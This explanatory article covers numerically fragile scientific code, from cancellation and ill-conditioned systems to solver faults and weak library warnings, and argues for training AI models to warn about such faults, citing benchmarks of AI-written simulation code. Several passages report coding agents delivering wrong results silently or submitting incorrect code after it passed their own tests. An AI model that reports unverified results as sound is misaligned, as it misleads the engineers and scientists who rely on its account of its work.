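# Training AI models to warn about numerically fragile scientific code

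## What makes scientific code numerically fragile

Scientific code uses mathematical models to calculate quantities such as the temperature along a rod, the load on a bridge or the path of a satellite. AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a good deal of this code, and some of what they write runs without error but returns wrong numbers. Code is numerically fragile when it runs without error but its result can be badly wrong because of rounding, discretisation, the behaviour of a solver (the routine that solves the equations) or a missed solution. A specialist in numerical analysis, the study of approximate computation, can often see the danger and point it out. Training an AI model to do the same requires a clear account of the problems it should warn about.

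### Rounding and discretisation

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The usual format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Many ordinary numbers can't be stored exactly, such as 0.1, whose binary expansion repeats forever, so the computer stores a nearby number instead (Goldberg, 1991, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*). According to Nicholas Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), rounding to double precision changes a number by a relative amount of at most 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, and each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division adds at most one more error of that size. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ near 1 but 2 near 10¹⁶, so a program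 that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ gets 10¹⁶ back.

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can make these small errors large relative to the result. Goldberg computes b² − 4ac with three digits, for b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The two terms are 11.1556 and 11.1264, which round to 11.2 and 11.1. Their difference is 0.1, while the true value is 0.0292. The subtraction was exact, but it removed the correct leading digits and left the rounding errors from the multiplications. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation.

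Discretisation error comes from using finite steps or a finite grid, which code must do because a computer cannot follow a quantity through every instant or every point in space. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size should reach 2.718 after one unit of time. A program that takes ten equal steps, treating the growth rate as constant within each, gets 2.594, which is 4.6% too low. With a hundred steps it gets 2.705, about 0.5% too low. A finer step or a better stepping formula would reduce the error, but more digits would not, because the error does not come from rounding.

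### Ill-conditioned problems and unstable methods

Some problems magnify whatever error enters them. Consider two equations:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If the last number changes to 2.0002, a shift of one part in 20,000, the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. Both solutions are exact. The equations describe two nearly parallel lines, so a tiny shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.

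The condition number measures this sensitivity. Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines it as the largest possible ratio of relative change in the output to relative change in the input, in the limit of very small changes. For a function f of one variable it equals |x f′(x) / f(x)|. The definition leads directly to a rule that holds for small errors:

relative output error ≲ condition number × relative input error

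For a linear system with matrix A (the table of coefficients on the left-hand side), the condition number is κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, where the double bars denote a measure of size. One common measure is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 2.0001 for A in the example above. The inverse matrix has entries of about 10,000 and a size of 20,001, so κ is about 40,000. The relative change in the right-hand side was 0.00005, so by the rule the solution could change by up to 200%, and it actually changed by 100%.

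A problem is ill-conditioned when its condition number is so large that small input or rounding errors ruin the answer. How large that is depends on how many accurate digits you start with. As a rough guide, the textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* says that a condition number of 10ᵗ means losing about t digits. The two-equation system loses four or five digits out of 16, so double precision is easily enough if the coefficients are exact, but the answer is worthless if they come from measurements good to four decimal places. The same chapter builds a 14-by-14 matrix from the fractions 1/(i + j), where i and j are the row and column numbers. Its condition number is 5.8 × 10¹⁷, which is too large for double precision, and the computed solution has a relative error of 447%.

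Conditioning is a property of the problem and its data, whereas stability, as Higham explains in *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020), is a property of the method. Stability is defined using the backward error, which Higham describes in *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) as how much the input would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right. The forward error is how far the computed answer is from the true one. A backward stable method always keeps the backward error down to the size of a few rounding errors. Its answer to an ill-conditioned problem may still be far off, because the forward error can be as large as the condition number times the backward error, but no method working at the same precision could guarantee a more accurate answer. An unstable method loses more digits than the problem's conditioning makes unavoidable.

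Goldberg gives an everyday example of the latter. Someone deposits $100 a day in an account that pays 6% a year, compounded daily. In single precision (24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones), the standard formula gives $37,615.45 after a year, while the correct balance is $37,614.05. The problem is well-conditioned, because a slightly different interest rate would give only a slightly different balance. The error arises when the formula adds 1 to the daily rate of 0.00016, which drops the rate's last digits, and it grows when the sum is raised to the 365th power. A rearranged formula, at the same precision, comes within two cents. A useful warning therefore has to identify whether the error comes from the formula or the problem itself. A better formula fixes the bank balance, but no formula helps with the two nearly parallel lines, where the user needs better data or a different way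 of posing the problem.

### Why a small residual does not prove a good answer

A small residual does not guarantee an accurate solution. The residual is what is left over when a solution is put back into the equations, and programs often report it or stop once it is small enough. In the two-equation system, x = 0, y = 2 is far from the true solution, but it satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. The values x = 1.001, y = 1.001 are within 0.1% of the true solution, but they miss both equations by about 0.002, so their residual is about twenty times larger.

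The condition number explains the reversal, since the relative error in the solution can be as large as κ times the relative residual. The usual solvers almost always produce a small relative residual. *Condition Numbers*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, points out that Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting (the standard method, which removes one unknown at a time and reorders the equations to avoid dividing by small numbers) does so however badly conditioned the system is. A small residual is therefore evidence that the solver worked properly, but not that the available digits were enough for an accurate solution.

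*Linear Systems in Matlab with Zero Residual* (Rump, 2018) gives examples of linear systems whose computed residual is exactly zero even though the computed solution is wrong. One has only two equations and a condition number of 8.35 × 10¹⁶. Matlab releases from 2008 to 2015 returned about half the true value for both unknowns, with a residual of zero and no warning. Releases from 2016 on still returned a wrong answer, but gave a warning. For a system of five equations, two releases returned solutions that differed in sign in every component, both with zero residual and both wrong by at least a factor of ten. Rump says at the outset that none of this surprises experts.

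Another of Rump's examples is a well-conditioned system that an unstable method solves badly. It has 65 unknowns, all equal to 1, and a condition number of 29.5. Elimination with partial pivoting is stable in nearly all practical cases, but here its rounding errors grow enormously, and one release returned −93 for one of the unknowns. No release from 1999 to 2017 gave a warning. Rump writes that neither the condition number nor the residual reveals the problem. That seems too strong for the residual, because with κ at 29.5, an error this large means a relative residual of at least 0.4, which any sensible check would catch. One round of correction based on the residual reduces the error to about 10⁻¹⁵. A residual is informative when the condition number is small, so someone has to check both.

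### Three ways code goes wrong

A program can crash, solve the wrong equations, or solve the right equations badly. A crash is a nuisance, but the user knows about it. Patrick Roache, an engineer in computational fluid dynamics, does not count a crash against a code's correctness "as long as the code does not lie to the user", and he adds that developers often make codes more robust by making them less accurate (Roache, 1998, *Verification of Codes and Calculations*). Crashes are also rarer than one might expect. Under the common standard for floating-point arithmetic, a program that divides by zero or overflows will by default set a flag and continue, with infinity or a special "not a number" value as the result.

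Code contains a specification error if it solves the wrong equations or uses the wrong coefficients or boundary conditions (what happens at the edges of the simulated region), however accurately it computes. A heat simulation with the conductivity in the wrong units still produces a smooth, believable temperature curve. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of physics simulations built with language models' help, describes two versions of this problem, neither of which produces a solver error. A "false summit" is a simulation that looks right to its operator but contains errors that only someone more expert would see. "Silent drift" starts from an unchecked parameter or geometric assumption that passes from one stage of the work to the next.

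Numerically fragile code solves the right equations badly, and testing a program once does not rule out fragility. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) distinguishes checking that a program implements its algorithm correctly from checking how accurately the algorithm solves the equations for the quantity of interest. A program can pass the first check and fail the second on its next input. Roache makes the same point about commercial software, whose buyers often assume that they don't need to check each new calculation if the code is good.

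Specification errors and fragile numerics are both hard to see because they produce ordinary-looking numbers. A normal software test compares a program's output with a known correct value, but scientists often write code because they do not know the answer. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found that this difficulty, which software engineers call the oracle problem, is a central obstacle to testing. Even with an approximate answer, the tester must decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and rounding and discretisation errors can hide a real fault inside that tolerance. The review mentions several geoscience programs that produced reasonable but essentially different results, and scientists who thought they had to change their physics when the problem was a small fault in the code.

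Testers need a reference solution, a trusted answer obtained independently, and some problems have one. *ASCEND* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for scientific computing and tries it on a heat-flow problem with two exact solutions, one for the original equation and one for its version on a grid, so that coding errors and discretisation errors show up separately. *ASCEND* also tests the checking program itself by planting ten defects, of which the first pass caught six. Three of the four misses came from faulty planting. The fourth was a real miss, in which a run had dropped from double to single precision without notice and the checker had relaxed its tolerance to match. On a system like the two nearly parallel lines, such a drop would leave two or three correct digits instead of eleven.

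Rerunning a job is a poor substitute for checking its result against a reference, because the same code on the same machine will usually repeat its rounding errors exactly. Asking an AI model for fresh code may not help much either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents (AI models that write, run and revise code on their own) on general software repairs and found that an agent's wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical from run to run. Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks. Those agents misread what the task asked for, so the finding applies most directly to specification errors.

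### Silent failures, warnings and false alarms

A silent failure is a wrong result delivered with no error message or warning. Not all studies measure it the same way. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), which tested AI-written scripts for construction safety, reports the share of scripts that fail a correctness check among those that run without error. This measure is workable, but it leaves out scripts that crash, and the study itself attributes the lowest rate among its models largely to that model's poor overall capability. The measure also doesn't account for whether the script or the model gave any warning of the problem.

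A warning is a statement, by the model or the program, that gives a specific reason why a result may be wrong, such as "The condition number is about 40,000 and your data have four decimals, so x and y may have no correct digits." "Please verify these results" doesn't count as a warning because it applies to every calculation.

A false alarm is a warning, or a refusal to answer, on a sound problem. Users who see enough false alarms stop reading warnings. Simple rules, such as warning whenever the condition number is large, easily produce them. A reader of Higham's note on condition numbers brought up the matrix with 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its condition number is 10¹⁰, but solving a linear system with it takes two separate divisions, each accurate to the last digit or so. Higham replied that finer, componentwise condition numbers deal with such cases.

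To give a good warning, a model must compute the answer correctly, recognise a fault, and report it, and it can have any of these abilities without the others. It might solve the two-equation system correctly without recognising that the answer depends on the fourth decimal. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents try to reproduce results from physics papers, found that when a run produced wrong output, or none, the agents almost never traced the cause. They could write code that looked like the named algorithm but could not tell whether it was scientifically correct. Agents that do check their work can check it badly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, 2026) analysed 249 failed attempts at finite element programs, which compute stresses and motion by dividing a structure into small pieces, to find out why agents submitted incorrect code after it had passed their own tests.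 A model may also recognise a large condition number while working but report only the two numbers in the solution. A test that checks only those numbers would not distinguish it from a model that never noticed.

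## The main numerical faults and the warning each one calls for

Six common faults let a program finish normally with a wrong answer: missed roots, false roots, cancellation, ill-conditioned systems, solver problems, and silently picking one of several valid solutions. Each has a quick test that exposes it. A competent programmer who ran the test would add a sentence or two of warning to the result, and a model trained to warn should write much the same thing.

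### Missed roots and false roots

A root of a function is a value of x at which the function equals zero. To find all the roots in a range, programs often evaluate the function at evenly spaced points and look for changes of sign, because a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must cross zero on the way. Consider the function

f(x) = (x − 1.02)(x − 1.07)(x − 3.05)

on the range 0 to 4, in steps of 0.1. The scan finds a sign change between 3.0, where f is −0.191, and 3.1, where f is 0.211. It finds nothing near 1, because f is −0.0029 at 1.0 and −0.0047 at 1.1. Between those two points the function rises to about 0.0013 and comes back down, so the program reports one root out of three.

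Repeating the scan with a step of 0.04 finds all three roots, but a smaller step can't prove that the list is complete. It can still miss a closer pair, or a root like that of (x − 1)², which touches zero without changing sign. The size of f is a better clue. In the original scan, it falls from 0.044 at x = 0.9 to 0.003 at 1.0 and is back to 0.043 at 1.2, without a sign change. A program can search every such dip more closely. For a polynomial, a routine that computes all the roots at once is better still. A good warning would be: "I looked for sign changes in steps of 0.1, so I may have missed pairs of roots closer together than that. The function comes very near zero around x = 1, so I suggest searching there with a much smaller step."

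The same fault can occur inside a library. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a differential equation solver called `solve_ivp`. It can also report "events", the points where some quantity crosses zero, but it can miss some of them even when its solution is accurate. A user's bug report, copied in Lightrun's *events in scipy.integrate.solve_ivp do not behave as expected*, concerns an equation whose exact solution is a cubic with roots at −6, −2 and 2. The solver reported only the root at −6 and returned a success flag. Its first three steps were 0.105, 1.05 and 10.5 long, and the third ran from −6.84 to 3.71, passing over all three roots. The solver's formula is exact for this equation, so the estimated error was practically zero and each step could be ten times longer than the one before.

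A sign change can also occur where there is no root. Bisection repeatedly halves an interval and keeps the half where the function has opposite signs at the two ends. The function tan x − x is 0.557 at x = 1 and −4.185 at x = 2, so bisection can start on this interval. It converges to 1.5708, which is π/2, where the tangent jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. The first positive root is near 4.493.

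Evaluating the function once more, at the returned point, exposes the error. Within 10⁻¹² of the jump, the magnitude of tan x − x is about 10¹² or more, whereas near a root it should be close to zero. Multiplying the function by cos x gives sin x − x cos x, which has the same roots and no jumps. This is positive at both 1 and 2, so bisection would fail its initial sign check. The model should give this warning: "1.5708 is not a root. The function changes sign there because it jumps between plus and minus infinity, and it has no root between 1 and 2."

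### Cancellation

The expression (1 − cos x)/x² approaches 0.5 as x approaches zero. At x = 10⁻⁸, cos x is 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the largest double-precision number below 1 is 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The cosine therefore rounds to exactly 1, so the subtraction gives 0 and the program returns 0 instead of 0.5.

A zero might make someone suspicious, but at x = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ the cosine rounds to the floating-point number just below 1, and the program returns 0.77, which looks like any other result. The formula's relative error can reach about 10⁻¹⁶/x², so it gives about eight correct digits at x = 10⁻⁴, about six at 10⁻⁵ and none at 10⁻⁸.

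The identity 1 − cos x = 2 sin²(x/2) removes the subtraction:

(1 − cos x)/x² = ½ [sin(x/2) / (x/2)]²

At x = 10⁻⁸ the right-hand side returns 0.5. The case x = 0 still needs a separate line of code, because the formula would divide zero by zero there. A programmer can test a formula for cancellation by evaluating it at a few small values of x in ordinary precision and again with 50 digits, which takes a few lines of Python.

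A model that is writing the code should use the better formula, and then there is nothing to warn about. It should give a warning when it is only reviewing code, or when someone has already computed results: "Below about x = 10⁻⁵ this formula loses ten or more of its 16 digits, and at 10⁻⁸ it returns 0 instead of 0.5. I recommend replacing it with the half-angle form and recomputing any results that used small x."

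### Ill-conditioned systems

The Hilbert matrix has the entry 1/(i + j − 1) in row i and column j. It arises in finding the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on for a least-squares polynomial fit to a function between 0 and 1. Its condition number grows fast with its size. Tutorial Reference's *How to Calculate Matrix Condition Number in NumPy* lists 524 for the 3-by-3 matrix, 477,000 for the 5-by-5 and 1.6 × 10¹³ for the 10-by-10. For the 12-by-12 matrix it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Multiplying this by the double-precision rounding error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ gives 1.9, so rounding alone could cause an error as large as the solution.

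A simple test that needs no theory is to choose a solution, such as twelve ones, multiply it by the matrix to get a right-hand side, solve the system and count how many digits of the computed solution are correct. With real data, where the solution is unknown, one can instead change the last digit or two of the right-hand side, solve again and see how much the solution changes. For the 12-by-12 Hilbert matrix, a change of 10⁻¹⁶ in the worst direction moves the solution by about 1.

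Computing the condition number itself also works but can be slow. In the mailing-list post *Checking matrix condition number*, a user with a 6,400-row matrix found that computing the condition number took about 20 times as long as computing the inverse. Libraries that check automatically instead use a rough estimate that reuses work from solving the system and adds little computing time.

Not every output of an ill-conditioned calculation is equally bad. In the polynomial fit, large errors in the individual coefficients mostly cancel when the program adds the terms up, so the fitted curve can be good to several digits even if no coefficient is. A user who only wants to draw the curve may have no problem at all. A warning should make this distinction: "The 12 coefficients may have no correct digits, because the condition number is about 10¹⁶. The curve between 0 and 1 is probably still good.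 To check, change the last digit of the data and refit; if the coefficients change completely, use Legendre polynomials instead of powers of x." (Legendre polynomials are a standard set that avoids the near-duplication among high powers of x.)

### Solver trouble

**Skipping a pulse.** A variable-step integrator solves a differential equation step by step in time, choosing the length of each step from an estimate of the error. Suppose y starts at 0 and changes only during a short pulse, when its rate of change is 100 from t = 50 to t = 50.01. By t = 100, y should be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

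The rate is zero before the pulse, so the estimated error is also zero and the steps grow. If the first step is 10⁻⁶ and each one is ten times longer than the last, as in the bug report about events, the eighth step ends near t = 11 and the ninth can cover all the remaining time. SciPy's default method evaluates the rate at only a few points within that step, at about t = 29, 38, 82, 90 and 100. The rate is zero at all of them, so the solver returns y = 0 with a success status. SciPy sets no upper limit on the step length unless the user supplies one.

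The engineering software company TECHNIA describes a simulation that failed in the same way and suggests two remedies: limit the step length, or force the solver to stop at the start and end of the pulse. In the example above, a step limit of 0.01 would require at least 10,000 steps, while stopping at 50 and 50.01 splits the problem into three intervals that are each easy to solve. TECHNIA notes that the forced stops often reduce total computation.

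However, they require knowing when the pulse occurs. For pulses at unknown times, Hynick, Keast and Muir (2004) propose sampling the defect, the amount by which the solver's curve fails to satisfy the equation between steps. In the example the curve is flat, so the defect is 100 inside the pulse, but the samples have to be less than 0.01 apart to be sure of hitting it. Hynick et al. also point out that the problem matters most for high-order and stiff solvers, which are designed to take large steps. Switching to a more sophisticated solver may therefore make it worse. A suitable warning is: "The solver took a step of 89 time units and may have skipped the pulse at t = 50, in which case y is 0 instead of 1. I suggest rerunning it with stops at 50 and 50.01."

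**Explicit methods on stiff equations.** A stiff equation has very fast and slow parts together. One example is

y′ = −1000(y − cos t)

The solution drops onto the slow curve cos t within a few thousandths of a time unit and then follows it closely. An explicit method calculates the next value from rates already calculated. Euler's method, the simplest, treats the rate as constant within each step, so a step of length h multiplies the distance between y and the curve by about 1 − 1000h.

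With h = 0.01 that factor is −9, so an initial distance of 1 grows to 3.5 billion in ten steps, which nobody would overlook. With h = 0.002 the factor is −1, and the computed y keeps jumping from one side of the curve to the other, which an engineer could easily take for a real vibration. With h = 0.0019 the factor is −0.9, and 35% of the distance remains after ten steps, although the true solution has practically reached the curve. An implicit method uses the rate at the end of the step, which it has to solve for. The simplest one divides the distance by 1 + 1000h at each step, or 11 for h = 0.01, and is stable for steps of any length.

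A variable-step explicit solver usually avoids the explosion by taking tiny steps, so the first symptom is a slow run. SciPy's documentation recommends starting with the explicit method RK45 if in doubt, and suspecting stiffness if it needs unusually many iterations, diverges or fails. The danger is that the user then loosens the error tolerance to speed up the run. SciPy's default tolerances are already poor for stiff problems, according to a reply in the forum thread *Solver instability for my specific application*. The test for stiffness is to run an implicit method, such as SciPy's Radau or BDF, and compare its answer and number of evaluations with those of the explicit solver. For the fixed step of 0.002, the warning would be: "The equation is stiff, and the oscillation of about ±1 is an artifact of the step length. Switch to Radau or BDF and check that the oscillation disappears."

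**Ignoring the status of an iterative solver.** Programs often solve very large linear systems by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds, until it is good enough or they reach a limit on the number of rounds. If each round removes 1% of the remaining error, 37% of the original error is left after 100 rounds, and reducing it to a millionth of its original size takes 1,375 rounds. A solver with a limit of 100 will return the poor answer along with a status code for "not converged".

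SciPy's conjugate gradient solver `cg` returns the solution and a convergence status as a pair, so a line such as `x, _ = cg(A, b)` discards the status. Checking the status isn't always enough, because some home-made solvers stop when two successive guesses barely differ. If each round removes only 1% of the error, a change of 0.001 means the error is still about 0.1. A second test is to allow many more rounds and see whether the answer changes. For a discarded status, the warning is: "The solver reached its limit of 100 rounds without converging, and more than a third of the starting error may remain. Raise the limit to 2,000 and check that the status is 0."

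### Several valid solutions

A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the number or stability of the solutions changes. If you press lightly on the ends of a thin ruler, it stays straight. Beyond a certain load, it bows to one side or the other. The straight position still satisfies the equations, but the slightest disturbance will push the ruler out of it.

A simple model of this is rx − x³ = 0, where x is the sideways displacement and r measures how far the load is above the critical value. For negative r the only solution is x = 0. For r = 0.04 there are three: 0, 0.2 and −0.2. Newton's method, which follows the slope of the function from a starting guess towards a root, finds one of them, and the choice depends on the guess in an erratic way:

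| Starting guess | Solution found |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 |

All three answers are correct, so neither the residual nor the solver's status will show a problem. Running the solver from several starting points tests whether the answers agree. A stability check also helps. If x changes at the rate rx − x³, the slope r − 3x² shows whether a small disturbance grows or dies out. The slope is 0.04 at x = 0, so the disturbance grows, and −0.08 at x = ±0.2, so it dies out there. A program that started from 0.05 would report that the ruler stays straight, although a real one would bow.

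Close to the bifurcation, the bowed solutions are also very sensitive to the load. They are at x = ±√r, so increasing r from 0.0001 to 0.0004 doubles the displacement. A competent programmer would write: "The equations have three solutions at this load, and the program returned x = 0 because of its starting guess. That solution is unstable. The ruler would bow to 0.2 on one side or the other, and this model doesn't determine which side."

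### What numerical libraries already report

Libraries detect some of these faults automatically. For linear systems, functions differ in what they report, even within one library. A matrix is singular if its system has no unique solution, and nearly singular if its condition number is extremely large.

| Function | Exactly singular | Nearly singular |
|---|---|---|
| MATLAB's backslash operator | Warning | Warning |
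| `scipy.linalg.solve` | Error | Warning |
| `scipy.linalg.inv` | Error | Warning, from version 1.17.0 |
| `scipy.linalg.lu_factor` (version 1.9.3) | Warning | Nothing |
| `scipy.sparse.linalg.spsolve` | Warning | Nothing |
| `numpy.linalg.solve` | Error | Nothing |
| `numpy.linalg.inv` | Error | Sometimes an error |

MATLAB, a commercial system for technical computing, estimates the reciprocal of a matrix's condition number, called `rcond`. According to *mldivide*, a page in MathWorks' MATLAB documentation, the backslash operator warns when `rcond` is below about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ but continues the calculation. In the page's example, a 4-by-4 system triggers the warning even though the residual is exactly zero. MATLAB returned 1.5, 2.5, −0.5 and 0.5, but four ones are also an exact solution, because each row of the matrix adds up to 34 and every entry of the right-hand side is 34. The system therefore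 has infinitely many solutions, and the warning was the only sign of this.

Such a low threshold makes the absence of a warning weak evidence that the result is accurate. The 12-by-12 Hilbert matrix triggers the warning, but the 11-by-11 matrix does not, although its condition number is about 5 × 10¹⁴ and up to 14 or 15 of the 16 digits may be lost. The threshold also takes no account of measurement error. The two nearly parallel lines would never trigger a warning, however rough the measurements, so only someone who knows where the numbers came from can point out the danger.

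SciPy's `solve` also raises an error for a singular matrix and warns about an ill-conditioned one. According to SciPy's release notes, its matrix inverse function gained the same warning only in version 1.17.0, so a script can produce the warning on one computer but not on another with an older version. Users can also tell `solve` that a matrix has a special structure, which it then doesn't verify. In an example from the documentation, the user declares a matrix diagonal when it isn't, and SciPy returns 1 and 0.25 without an error, although the correct solution is −1 and 1.

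Code that solves many systems with the same matrix often factorises it once and reuses the factors. In SciPy 1.9.3, the factorising routine `lu_factor` warns only if a diagonal entry of the result is exactly zero (source file *decomp lu*). A programmer who switches from `solve` to `lu_factor` for speed therefore loses the warning about ill-conditioning. For sparse matrices, which store only the nonzero entries, SciPy likewise defines `MatrixRankWarning` only for exactly singular matrices.

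NumPy, the array library underneath SciPy, has the weakest warnings of the three. The documentation of its `solve` function lists an error for singular matrices but nothing for nearly singular ones. Even the error is unreliable, because rounding usually turns an exact zero into a tiny number that passes the singularity check. The documentation of NumPy's inverse function demonstrates this with a 3-by-3 matrix whose third row is twice the first plus the second. The matrix has no inverse, but NumPy returns one with entries as large as 10¹⁵ and raises no error. The page suggests computing the condition number separately, which here is 8.7 × 10¹⁷.

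*Numpy, MATLAB and singular matrices*, a 2013 post on the blog Walking Randomly, solves the same singular system in both programs. Both return −39, 63 and −24, which is a valid solution, as is 0, −15 and 15, but only MATLAB gives a warning. People watching the demonstration generally felt that NumPy should have given one too. Ahmadia (2013), in *Handling warnings when solving nearly-singular matrices*, raised the complaint on NumPy's mailing list and offered to write a patch. More than a decade later, NumPy's documentation still lists no such warning. This matters for AI-written code because `numpy.linalg.solve` is an obvious first choice for solving a small linear system in Python.

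Differential equation solvers and iterative solvers report a status, but a status of "success" doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. In the bug report about events, the solver returned a success flag with an accurate message that it had reached the end of the interval, yet it had missed two of the three roots. MATLAB's root finder `fzero` is more helpful with false roots, because it has a status code (−5) for a search that may have converged to a singular point such as the jump in tan x.

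No standard library will warn about cancellation in a formula, because each operation in it is correct to the last digit. A solver also can't detect that the user wanted all the roots or expected the ruler to bow. Whoever wrote the code has to warn about these faults.

### How calling code loses a warning

Even when a library detects a fault, its warning often doesn't reach the code that uses the result. Python normally sends warnings to a separate error stream, while the numbers go back to the calling program. If a function solves a system and returns only the solution x, the rest of the program receives no sign of the warning. By default, Python also prints identical warnings from the same line only once, so a loop over thousands of bad matrices may produce a single line in a log. Many scripts turn warnings off to keep their output tidy.

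A status code is even easier to miss, because the caller has to ask for it or read it. MATLAB's `fzero` returns its code as the third output, so someone who writes `x = fzero(f, [1 2])` never receives it. Codes also differ between routines. In SciPy's older interface for differential equations, a positive code means success and a negative one means failure. In `solve_ivp`, 0 means the solver reached the end. In `cg`, 0 means success and a positive number means the solver did not converge. A check copied from one routine to another can therefore accept results it should reject.

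Error handling can also hide a fault. For example, a program might catch the error for a singular matrix and fall back on the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that always exists. If the system has infinitely many solutions, the pseudoinverse picks the one with the smallest norm. That may be a sensible choice, but if the program doesn't report it, the user never sees the error that would have revealed the problem.

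The simplest remedy is to make serious warnings stop the program. IMSL's *Error Handling*, the documentation of a commercial numerical library, suggests treating some warnings as errors and gives ill-conditioned matrices as its example. In Python, one line of code does this for SciPy's `LinAlgWarning`. The drawback is more false alarms. A gentler option is to return the warning and the status with the answer, so that the next function, or the model writing the final summary, can use them.

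### What a useful warning contains

For a nearly singular matrix, MATLAB prints "Matrix is close to singular or badly scaled. Results may be inaccurate", followed by the value of `rcond`. This is better than nothing, and an expert can work out the rest, but most users can't. A model that has written the code also has information about the task that MATLAB lacks. A useful warning has four parts.

1. **The cause.** It should be specific enough to suggest a remedy. "Numerical instability" is too vague for that.
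2. **The affected output.** In the polynomial fit the coefficients are suspect and the curve probably isn't. Without that information a user may discard a good result or rely on a bad one.
3. **The likely size of the error.** For a linear system, the condition number provides a rough estimate. Sometimes no estimate is possible, as with missed roots, and then the warning should give the limits of the search: "pairs of roots less than 0.1 apart may be missing". An invented percentage would be worse than none.
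4. **A check the user can run.** It should be cheap, and the user should know what result to expect if the answer is sound. "Rerun it with stops at 50 and 50.01; y should end at 1" meets both conditions.

The check also protects the user against a mistaken warning. If the model warns that a solver skipped a pulse and the rerun gives the same answer, the user has lost only a minute. The model can often run the check itself before it replies. It should then report the outcome, and it can leave out the warning if the rerun gives the same answer.

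## How often AI-written simulation code gives wrong results

The value of such warnings depends on how often AI-written code needs them. To measure this, a researcher specifies a task precisely enough that it has one right answer, obtains a reference solution, runs the model's code and checks whether the two results agree within a stated tolerance. The researcher needs to count separately the programs that fail to run, those that run but give a wrong result, and those that give the right one.

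Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SciML Agents*, published enough detail to show what a single success rate hides. They asked language models to turn a description in plain words, such as a capacitor discharging through a resistor, into Python code that sets up and solves the right differential equation. A result counted as right if its relative error over the whole curve was below 1%. They also fine-tuned several small models (trained them further) on 900 problems with worked solutions, and kept another 100 for testing. Their percentages convert to these counts per 100 problems:

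| Model | Did not run | Ran, wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 79 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | 0 | 13 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 3 | 12 | 85 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 10 | 86 |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 2 | 5 | 93 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama2-7B's right answers from 10 to 87. It also raised the number of wrong answers that came without an error from 11 to 13, because programs that used to crash now ran. As a share of the programs that ran, wrong answers fell from 52% to 13%. The count can rise while the share falls whenever an improvement mainly removes crashes. The share is useful for judging how far to trust a program that has just run, and the count for estimating how many bad results will get into a project.

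### Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, made this kind of count for MOOSE, an open-source program for finite element simulation. Their benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests that each ask a model to write a MOOSE input file. Each request gives the equations, coefficients, boundary conditions and time span in an engineer's vocabulary, and experts wrote a reference file for each one. Nearly half the requests concern heat conduction, and the rest cover flow through porous materials, elastic and permanent deformation, and the growth of different phases within a material. Some are multiphysics problems, in which several physical processes affect each other.

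The structure of these files makes it possible to check them without running them. Consider a rod with fixed temperatures at both ends and a heater inside. The temperature T satisfies kT″ + q = 0, where k is the conductivity and q the heat supplied. The finite element method multiplies this equation by a test function ψ and integrates, which gives

∫ k ψ′T′ dx − ∫ ψ q dx = 0

In a MOOSE file, objects called kernels supply the two integrals. HeatConduction supplies the one with k, and HeatSource supplies the one with q. A file that leaves out HeatSource still runs, because a rod without a heater is a valid problem.

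Song and colleagues wrote a verifier that recovers the equations a file encodes by looking up every kernel and boundary condition in a table and taking the coefficients from the material data. It then compares these equations item by item with those of the expert's file, without running a solver or using a language model as a judge. Each check is marked satisfied, violated or unresolved, and numbers must agree to one part in a million. If the table lacks an object, or the verifier can't work out a value, the check is unresolved and the file can't pass.

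A report on a file written by GPT-5.4 gives the heat conduction coefficient as "expected 30.0, found 1.0". In the heated rod, that mistake would make the heater's contribution to the temperature 30 times too large, but the curve would still be smooth.

The table below shows the results out of 220 requests. In the top three rows, the models wrote the file directly from the request. The other rows come from a separate audit, in which each model first wrote the specification it meant to implement. Files not counted in the last two columns had unresolved checks but no confirmed violation.

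| Model | Files that ran | With a violation | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, with specification | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with specification | 78 | 52 (67%) | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with specification | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with specification | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
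| GPT-6.1 Terra, with specification | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

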